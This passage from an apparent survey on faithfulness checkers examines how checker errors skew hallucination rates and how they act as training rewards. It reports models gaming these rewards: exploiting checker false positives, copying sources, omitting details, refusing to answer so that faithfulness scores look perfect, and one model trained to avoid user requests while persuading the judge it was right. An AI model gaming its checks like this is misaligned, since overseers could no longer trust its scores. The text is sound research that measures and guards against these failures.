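The reported rate cannot fall below 1 − TPR, so even a system that never made an unsupported claim would get 10% from A and 2% from B. Multiplying u by J also shrinks real differences. If a system halved its true rate from 10% to 5%, A's reported rate would fall only from 15% to 12.5%.

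The reported rate equals the true rate u only when u = (1 − TPR)/(1 − J), which is 20% for A and 4% for B. A checker overstates true rates below this value and understates those above it, so at a true rate of 10%, A's reported rate is too high and B's is too low.

### Answers with several claims

Under the strict rule, an answer passes only if all its claims pass. If a checker's errors are independent, an answer with five supported claims passes checker A with probability 0.90⁵, or 59%, and checker B with probability 0.98⁵, or 90%. If one of the five claims is unsupported, the answer still passes A 26% of the time and B 44% of the time.

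These errors are larger for whole answers than for single claims. If the unsupported 10% of claims are scattered at random, 41% of five-claim answers contain at least one. A would flag 56% of the answers, so its error grows from +5 points to about +15. B would flag 30%, so its error grows from −3 points to about −11.

Godbole and Jia found the same growth in real data. The figures below are for one of the six systems that wrote summaries for TofuEval-MediaSum. On this dataset, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, another model in the MiniCheck series, has almost the same balanced accuracy (68.8%) as GPT-4-turbo (68.5%).

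| | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 19.2% | 6.3% | 31.4% |
| Summaries with an unsupported claim | 49.0% | 19.2% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo's error grew from −12.9 points for claims to −29.8 for summaries, its worst result on the dataset. Wrong labels may explain some of this error. When Seo and colleagues rechecked a sample of the labels, they upheld only 31 of 50 "unsupported" ones. If the same proportion held for this system, its true rate of unsupported claims would be about 12%, which would halve GPT-4-turbo's error for claims and increase MiniCheck-RoBERTa's.

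A pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), scored twenty answers with RAGAS, a toolkit that includes a faithfulness checker. All twenty got less than full marks, including the five that the study's author had judged free of unsupported claims. Either accumulated false alarms or an overly strict checker would produce this result.

Errors within an answer are probably correlated. Checkers tend to flag supported claims that share few words with the source, and a writer who paraphrases one sentence is likely to paraphrase the next. Suppose all of A's false alarms fall in a fifth of the answers, where it flags half of the supported claims. Its TPR is still 0.90 overall, but 81% of fully supported answers now pass instead of 59%. Correlation also makes some bad answers harder to catch. If an answer contains two unsupported claims, A misses both 16% of the time when its errors are independent,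 but up to 40% when they are correlated.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured such a correlation for a program that verifies mathematical answers. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between errors was 0.53, so the eight verdicts provided only as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for simple formatting problems and between 0.38 and 0.69 for more complex answers, such as fractions and intervals. Claims within one answer may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

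### Recovering the true rate

Anyone who knows a checker's error rates can solve the equation for u:

u = (r + TPR − 1)/(TPR − FPR)

For A, this gives (0.15 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 10%. For B, it gives (0.07 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.98 − 0.48), also 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Some papers treat "unsupported" as the positive verdict, so their TPR is the TNR here.

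Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to LLM judges. They estimate TPR and TNR from a human-labelled sample. The share of bad answers in this sample can differ from the share in the material being measured, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The number of labels limits the precision of the result. If a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 and passes 30% of the answers, it takes about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points.

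One could also estimate the rate from those labels alone, without the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the judge makes the estimate more precise, assuming that it can grade an unlimited number of answers. By their formula, a judge with equal TPR and TNR needs a balanced accuracy of about 85% when half the claims are unsupported, and about 93% when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though a judge was on an easier benchmark. The best checkers on LLM-AggreFact at the start of 2025 scored about 77%, which would also have been too low.

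The error rates also have to refer to the same unit as the reported rate, so TPR and TNR for claims can't correct a rate for whole answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions, found that a judge caught about a fifth of failure patterns, and acknowledges that this figure can't properly correct a rate per conversational turn. In one batch the judge reported no failures. The paper argues that a reported 0% sets no limit on the true rate unless people also label some of the data. A judge would report 0% if the system had no failures or if the judge missed them all.

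### When the error rates shift

The correction assumes that TPR and TNR stay the same. Suppose A's TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on a new set of heavily paraphrased answers, in which 10% of the claims are unsupported, as before. A now flags 24% of the claims. Correcting this with the old TPR gives 28%, which is further from the true 10% than the reported 24%. A drop of δ in TPR raises the reported rate by (1 − u) × δ and the corrected rate by (1 − u) × δ/J, so the same drop distorts the corrected rate more when the checker is weaker.

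Error rates often shift this much between datasets. In Godbole and Jia's tests, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly flagged 5.5% of supported claims in RAGTruth's recent-news summaries and 46.8% in ExpertQA. It passed 9.3% of unsupported claims in one dataset and 69.5% in another. Users of the correction still have to assume that the checker's error rates are stable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments, uses them to correct a rate over 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

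Godbole and Jia also tested whether error rates carry over between systems within a dataset. They calibrated Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the labelled claims of one of RAGTruth's six writing models, then estimated the share of unsupported claims for the other five. They repeated this using each model's labelled claims in turn. The table gives the average error in percentage points for each part of RAGTruth.

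| Method | CNN/DailyMail summaries | Recent-news summaries | MS MARCO answers | Yelp descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.9 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Correction with TPR and FPR | 15.3 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 26.9 |
| Threshold that matches the labelled rate | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Threshold with the best balanced accuracy | 14.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 |

The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four parts, partly because unsupported claims were sometimes scarce. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims in the CNN/DailyMail summaries were unsupported, too few to measure the checker's TNR, and calibrating on them gave an average error of 65.6 points. Calibrating on any of the four models with at least 4.8% unsupported claims gave an error of about two points, roughly half the unadjusted error. But on the Yelp descriptions, calibrating on Mistral-7B gave an error of 17.7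 points, slightly more than with no adjustment, even though 21.7% of its claims were unsupported. Scarcity can't easily explain that error, so the checker's error rates probably differed between models.

Choosing the threshold so that the flagged share matched the human one worked best everywhere. This makes false alarms and misses cancel out, but the individual verdicts may be no more accurate. The errors cancel exactly only for a system with the same true rate as the labelled one. If that rate is u*, a system with true rate u has a reported rate of u* + J × (u − u*). With J at 0.5 and a threshold tuned at 10%, a system with a true rate of 20% would appear to have 15%. The method therefore gives better rates on average but can understate differences between systems.

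### Comparing systems

For each pair of systems, Godbole and Jia tested whether the human labels and the checker's verdicts agreed about any statistically significant difference between the two. Averaged over eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. In most of these errors, only the labels or only the verdicts showed a significant difference. The paper reports that no checker reversed a significant difference, although its results for MS MARCO include one reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa. A checker is therefore more reliable for large gaps between systems than for small ones.

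On TofuEval-MediaSum, the six systems' true rates of unsupported claims, based on human labels, ranged from 18.6% to 20.4%, with no significant difference between any of them. GPT-4-turbo's estimates were between 11.2% and 12.7% for five of the systems and 6.3% for the sixth. A developer who switched to the sixth system could report that unsupported claims had fallen by about half, when they had hardly changed. The data don't show why GPT-4-turbo's estimate for that system was so much lower, but a difference in style could be the cause. If a new version of a system copies more of the source's wording, a checker will tend to raise fewer false alarms and miss more real errors, both of which lower the reported rate.

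A system can also lower its measured hallucination rate by saying less. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) describes "faithfulness masking", in which a model that refuses every question gets a perfect faithfulness score. When told not to make things up, ChatGPT-5-mini came close to this on difficult long documents, with nearly perfect faithfulness scores where it failed to extract the answers. A reported fall in hallucination is more convincing if the developer also gives the share of questions answered and measures the checker's TPR and TNR on output from both versions of the system.

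Correcting both systems with a shared TPR and TNR can make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam for language models. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

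| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction favored the wrong model with high confidence, and using separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, identified the better model but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before relying on any corrected comparison. The judge in this case graded correctness instead of support, but the same algebra applies to both.

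The choice of judge can also determine whether one model appears to lead another. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10 higher than another model when Haiku was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the gap was −0.02, well within the margin of error. The 0.10 lead was only just significant, and the study had thirty cases.

Public rankings can have the same problems. Vectara runs a leaderboard on which its own detector scores each model's summaries and counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the company has tracked models this way since 2023, and they cite limitations in current detectors as a reason for further work. Small gaps on such a leaderboard can't be treated as differences in faithfulness until people have labelled summaries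 from the models concerned.

### Alarms when errors are rare

Users of a filter in a deployed product need to know how many of the claims it flags are unsupported. In the first example, where 10% of claims are unsupported, 40% of the claims A flags are real errors, compared with 74% for B. If only 1% of claims were unsupported, A would flag 105 in a thousand, of which six would be real errors, and B would flag 25, of which five would be. A reviewer would read about seventeen of A's flagged claims, or five of B's, for each error found. A would miss four of the ten errors and B would miss five.

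Two filters with similar accuracy can also send different claims for review. Godbole and Jia measured what share of the claims flagged by either GPT-4-turbo or Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were flagged by both. The share was below 50% on five of fourteen datasets and below 65% on nine. Agreement was lower where unsupported claims were rare. Part of the mismatch can arise because one checker flags more claims than the other. For A and B above, the share could not exceed 70/150, or 47%, even if A flagged every claim that B did. Still, a developer who studies only the claims one checker flags may get a skewed picture of a system's mistakes.

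Disagreement between checkers can help reviewers decide where to look. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 of the 14,274 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. They estimated that 3.2% of the accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong, with a range from 95 to 963. Of the claims that a second judge disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of a random sample. The experts found only five errors, so the ratio between these rates is rough. The errors were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

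### Scores belong to a checker and a benchmark

The share of unsupported claims also affects some scores that researchers use to rank detectors, such as F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best probe that Rathmayr and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.763 on all of RAGTruth, where 34.9% of responses contain something unsupported. At the same threshold, its F1 fell to about 0.40 on responses from the two models that produced unsupported content in only about 10% of their responses. If a detector caught 80% of bad responses and wrongly flagged 17% of good ones, that change in rate alone would lower its F1 from about 0.76 to 0.48. The lower rate therefore probably explains most of the probe's fall, and the rest reflects responses that were harder for it to judge.

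Belikova and Rykov express a score's dependence on the benchmark as a formula in *Mycelium*. The score of a detector d on a benchmark B is

S(d; B) = average over B of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

The detector takes an input x, an output y and the evidence E. The step Π converts the detector's result into the benchmark's format, for example by applying a threshold or combining verdicts on claims into one for the answer. The measure μ then compares the converted result with the label ℓ.

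Their own experiment scores the same marks and changes only the measure. In Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which several people marked the hallucinated passages in each text, they treated one person's marks as a detector's output and combined everyone else's into the reference. In 376 cases, that person had marked a narrower stretch inside a passage that the others had marked. These marks scored 0.032 when the measure required identical boundaries, 0.605 when it counted shared characters, and 1.000 when it counted any mark inside the reference passage as correct. The last measure also gives a perfect score to marks that cover only one character of each passage.

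## How wrong verdicts act as a training reward

A wrong verdict in an evaluation distorts a figure that someone can later correct. When verdicts are used as a training reward, they determine which texts a model learns to write, so a checker's errors can become patterns in the model's writing. The overall error rate is a poor measure of the harm, which depends on the kind of error.

### Three ways a verdict enters training

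The simplest way to train a model on a checker's verdicts is filtering. A developer has the model write many summaries, keeps the ones the checker passes, and trains the model further on those. If the checker wrongly passes an unsupported summary, the model is trained to imitate it.

Developers can also use verdicts to rank pairs of summaries. They take two summaries of the same article, one that passed and one that failed, and train the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. Training then treats a summary that wrongly passed as the better of the two.

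In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each and adjusts, repeating this for hundreds or thousands of steps. When a checker's verdicts serve as the reward, the checker soon judges text that its earlier verdicts have shaped. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward from an AI judge has the judge's blind spots, and that the trained model can learn to exploit them.

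Many recent experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If seven pass, each passing answer gets only about +0.4. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

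### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when the checker makes random errors. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers to a prompt is bad. The checker passes good answers at the rate TPR and bad ones at the rate FPR, so the overall pass rate is

q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR

The standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A good answer has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ, and a bad one has (FPR − q)/σ. The gap between them is (TPR − FPR)/σ, or J/σ, where J is Youden's index.

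The gap affects training only when a group contains both kinds of answer, which adds a factor of p(1 − p) to the update. The update acts on the log-odds of a bad answer, and converting log-odds back to a probability brings in the same factor again. With a learning rate η, the share of bad answers therefore changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and grows towards one if J is negative. A smaller positive J only slows the decline. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with a perfect checker.

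The result assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that training moves in small steps, and that the model sometimes produces a good answer. It also assumes that the checker's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is good or bad. For example, a checker that passes 20% of bad answers would have to pass 20% of every kind of bad answer.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They ran unit tests on each program and then flipped the verdicts at random. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy.

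| J | FPR | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The claim that noise affects only speed is less certain, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the accuracies were still far apart.

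At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their formula for late training, but that formula predicts faster progress with the checker that had only false positives, which did worse. Their main equation explains the result better. When 87% of answers are bad, J/σ is about 1.6 for the checker with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives, so training should initially progress more than twice as fast with the first.

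Models also differ in how much random noise they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes experiments in which Ang Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4.

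### What an average J can hide

Faithfulness checkers are more likely to pass unsupported claims that share many words with the source. Suppose, for example, that a checker passes 90% of supported claims. Of the unsupported claims, 95% are ordinary errors, and the checker passes 20% of these. The other 5% reuse the source's wording, for instance by attaching a real date to the wrong event, and the checker passes 95% of these. The overall false positive rate (FPR) is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.24, so J is about 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66.

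This checker gives claims that misuse the source's wording a higher average reward than supported claims, although the rule for random errors predicts that training against it should work well. It passes 90% of supported claims and 95% of claims that misuse the wording, so J for these two kinds is 0.90 − 0.95, or −0.05. Ranking has the same problem. When one claim of each kind is paired, the checker passes only the supported claim 4.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.05) and only the unsupported one 9.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.95). About two thirds of the usable pairs would therefore train the model to prefer the unsupported claim.

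One round of filtering raises the share of errors that reuse the source's wording from 5% to 20%. Of all the original errors, 23.75% pass the filter, including 4.75% that reuse the source's wording. The table shows further rounds for a model that starts with 80% supported claims, assuming that each retrained model reproduces the mix of claims that survived and that the pass rate for each kind of claim stays the same.

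| Rounds of filtering | Unsupported claims | Share of these that reuse the source's wording | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 6.2% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 54% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 85% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 96% | −0.02 |

Filtering at first removes more than nine tenths of the unsupported claims. The errors that remain are the ones this checker is worst at catching, so J falls below zero even though the checker hasn't changed. Further rounds then increase the share of unsupported claims. The increase is slow because the checker passes the remaining errors only slightly more often than supported claims, but after fifty rounds about 16% of claims would be unsupported. A developer who measured J only before training would have no warning of this.

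### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Rate or Fate?*, the noise is independent of what the model writes, so the model can't get more false positives by writing in a particular way. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question or on a property of the answer. They trained two models on sums of long decimals and built errors into an otherwise perfect checker.

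Random errors only delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in a common format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English caused only a longer delay, because one model learned to answer in Chinese. False positives did lasting damage. When the checker also passed answers close to the right one, it was passing almost every wrong answer within about fifty steps, so the model stopped improving.

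Other runs rewarded any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviour that accompanied each word. A model that opened with "Certainly" still did the sum much as before, but a model that wrote "python" produced imitation code and invented its output. They measured this with conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the rewarded word would have under a perfect checker. Frequent words with a negative value led to collapse, and frequent words with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare words with a negative value died out.

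The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how much it harmed the models. In one experiment, the researchers had the checker pass near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. It passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. They call a false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. It follows almost directly from this definition that models will exploit such errors, so the idea is useful only if there is a way to identify them in advance.

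In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose a way to predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit. Before training, they multiply how often the model produces a given type of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it, and call the product exposure. Their main experiment had 36 GRPO runs on mathematics problems with seven judges, and the model exploited a flaw in twelve of the runs. The first type it exploited had the highest exposure in all twelve, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few answers pass and each one that does gets a large advantage. The model almost never produced these worthless answers by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to do so, and control runs without that step showed no exploitation.

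The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also note that there is no theory for exploitable errors comparable to the result for random ones.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

In most of these experiments, researchers had planted the checker's errors or primed the model to find them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in a real checker. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained the same small model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding it with the original tests in one set of runs and the additional tests in the other. Zhang registered the analysis plan before the main runs.

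After 400 steps, the models trained on the leaky tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks. The upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. During training, though, the leaky tests had given 8.37 points more reward. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and found that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the additional tests or their inputs.

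Training didn't amplify the false positives either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Two other model families showed no growth, and neither did runs of 800 steps, although for one of the families these longer runs could have missed a moderate rise. The untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes, so the leaky tests were rewarding errors that training hadn't created.

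This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical argument's fourth premise, that a model will exploit whatever its checker cannot detect. The design suggests two reasons these errors didn't spread. A wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favour it when both appear in the same group. Each gap in the tests is also specific to one task, so a program that gets through it doesn't help with the next task. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or longer training could give a different result.

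### Whether a KL penalty limits the damage

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rad and colleagues show that, when the checker's errors are random, the penalty makes the share of bad answers settle between zero and one. The sign of J still determines whether that share ends up lower or higher than at the start, so a penalty can prevent total collapse but can't make a misleading checker useful.

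Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined rewards that equal true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large overestimates falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, a model can obtain an arbitrarily high average reward by occasionally producing a hugely overrated text. Its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero, and its true quality is no better than before. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

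A checker's score cannot exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Their separate, reassuring result is harder to apply to checkers. It assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they say seems not to hold in practice. It also assumes that quality has no upper limit, whereas a claim is either supported or not.

In the earlier example, the share of unsupported claims after training depends heavily on β, which sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(reward/β). If the model can control only which kind of claim it writes, the odds of an error phrased in the source's wording, relative to a supported claim, grow by a factor of e^(0.05/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is 1.6, and unsupported claims fall from 20% of all claims before training to about 2%. At β = 0.01, the factor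 is 148, and 65% of claims are unsupported.

The penalty is also better at preventing bizarre outputs than plausible ones. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that a reward model overrated, and calculated that producing the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence, because the original model would almost never write it. Raising the share of a plausible error, such as a mistake phrased in the source's wording, from 1% to 10% of claims would add only about 0.14 units per claim if nothing else changed.

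### What carries over to faithfulness

The filtering example applies to any checker because it depends only on pass rates. GRPO likewise reinforces whatever passes more often than its group's average, whether the task is arithmetic or summarising. But the size of the effects in mathematics and code doesn't carry over to summarising, because the checker's errors and the model's alternatives are different.

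There are three reasons to expect more trouble with faithfulness. An error tied to wording can recur with every document, unlike a gap in the tests for a single programming task. Models already produce such errors, whereas the worthless answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments had to be planted. The judges in those experiments had a balanced accuracy of 93–99% on the model's ordinary answers, compared with about 77% for the best checkers on LLM-AggreFact at the start of 2025.

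More reassuringly, the checkers that Godbole and Jia tested passed only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap, well below the usual rate for supported claims. Training would therefore still make such errors less common overall, although they would make up a growing share of the remaining errors. The pass rate of 0.95 in the constructed example would require a narrower group of errors, which no one has shown to exist for any particular checker. A model can also get a high score by copying the source accurately.

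Developers can look for this kind of drift by having people label samples of the model's output throughout training and calculating the true positive and false positive rates for each sample. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates at the start and end of training. They cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a verifier's true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it judged grew stronger.

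### Labels made by models at every step

Human labels are expensive, so developers increasingly get labels from other models. This can create a loop in which a judge model labels the data used to train a checker, the checker's scores serve as the reward for training another model, and a related judge then evaluates that model.

Language models' verdicts are already used to train detectors of unsupported answers. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used the language model Mistral-7B to classify whether answers followed from a given passage. Its verdicts were the main labels for training probes, with no human annotation. High accuracy on these labels means that a probe matches Mistral's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

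In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges of general answer quality as a source of training rewards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce these scores, then used the judges to reward other models in GRPO training. After training, gpt-oss-120b graded these models on new prompts.

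When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, the failure was visible because the trained models' rewards kept rising while their grades from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. When the smaller judges had also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the trained models earned high grades from it too. These models had learned a formula for avoiding the user's request and persuading the judge that this was right. One of them, built on the small Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against a stronger model on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A KL penalty did not help.

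Imitating the first judge more closely improved the smaller judges by the usual measure, but it may also have made them miss more of the same errors, which the first judge would then fail to detect. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, so its failure doesn't show how a judge from another developer would have done. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a judge overrates a model because that model's training data came from a model related to the judge.

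It is an inference that the same would happen with faithfulness. Liu and colleagues' judges scored overall quality, which leaves more room for persuasion than the question of whether a source supports a claim. But the loop requires only that the labelling judge and the evaluating judge make the same errors. Suppose that training leaves 100 unsupported claims in a thousand, all of a kind that the labelling judge passes 95% of the time. If the same judge evaluates the result, it will catch 5 of them. An unrelated judge that passes such claims 30% of the time would catch 70. A developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which judge is right, so someone has to check a sample of the claims against their sources.

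## What models learn when they are rewarded for passing a checker

The entailment reward used for a summariser in 2018 compared each summary with a human-written one. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) instead scored summaries against the article itself and had people judge the results.

### Shorter summaries with fewer errors

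Roit and colleagues worked with XSum, a set of BBC news articles whose opening sentences serve as summaries of the rest. Opening sentences often contain facts that the article doesn't repeat, so a model trained on them learns to add unsupported details. They first trained T5, a language model, on these pairs in the usual way, then with reinforcement learning. The reward was the logarithm of the entailment probability that the large NLI model from *TRUE* assigned to the whole summary. A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Three raters then judged the summaries of 100 articles, with instructions to answer "no" for any slight flaw.

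| Largest T5 model | Before reinforcement learning | Stronger KL penalty | Weaker KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that the NLI model passes | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Fully supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers the important content, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
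| Density (roughly, the average length of a copied passage) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The share of summaries that raters judged fully supported doubled. Copying can't explain much of this increase, because density stayed below one token. The summaries did become shorter, which rewarding each summary as a whole encourages. If each detail independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a summary with four details is fully supported 66% of the time, and one with three details 73% of the time.

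The researchers looked at 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the model had left something out. In one example, two people were arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and the later summary omitted the reason for the arrest. In 13 others, the model used a broader description, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The raters evidently didn't mind these changes, since they also found the shorter summaries better at covering the important content. But the smallest T5 model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to about half the length of the reference summaries.

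The other standard worry about such rewards is that models learn to copy the source. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2022), Faisal Ladhak and colleagues asked how much of a summariser's gain in faithfulness comes from copying more. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, cite that work as finding that such gains often do come from copying. They also cite *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026) for a similar problem, that rewards for factual accuracy favour short, less detailed answers if they measure only the share of statements that are correct.

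### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues studied longer texts, in which a model answers a question from several retrieved passages. Their checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, judges one sentence at a time, and the reward R is the share of an answer's sentences that it passes. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. All other sentences are authored. The reward then splits into two parts:

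R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Here s_a is the share of authored sentences that the checker passes, s_c is the share of copied sentences that it passes, and ρ is the share of the answer's sentences that are copied. In an answer of n sentences, the ρn copied sentences contribute ρn × s_c passes, and the (1 − ρ)n authored sentences contribute (1 − ρ)n × s_a. Dividing the total passes by n and rearranging gives R.

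Before training, Qwen3.5-9B had an s_a of 0.847 for authored sentences and an s_c of 0.958 for copied ones on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. At these rates, an answer with a fifth of its sentences copied earns an average reward of 0.869, and one with four fifths copied earns 0.936. The model can therefore increase its reward by copying more, without making any authored sentence more reliable.

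That is roughly what happened in training. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. "Vacuous" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker also passes when the question is its only source, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. "Exact match" is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's text.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
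|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| Ranked pairs | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
| Ranked pairs, equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

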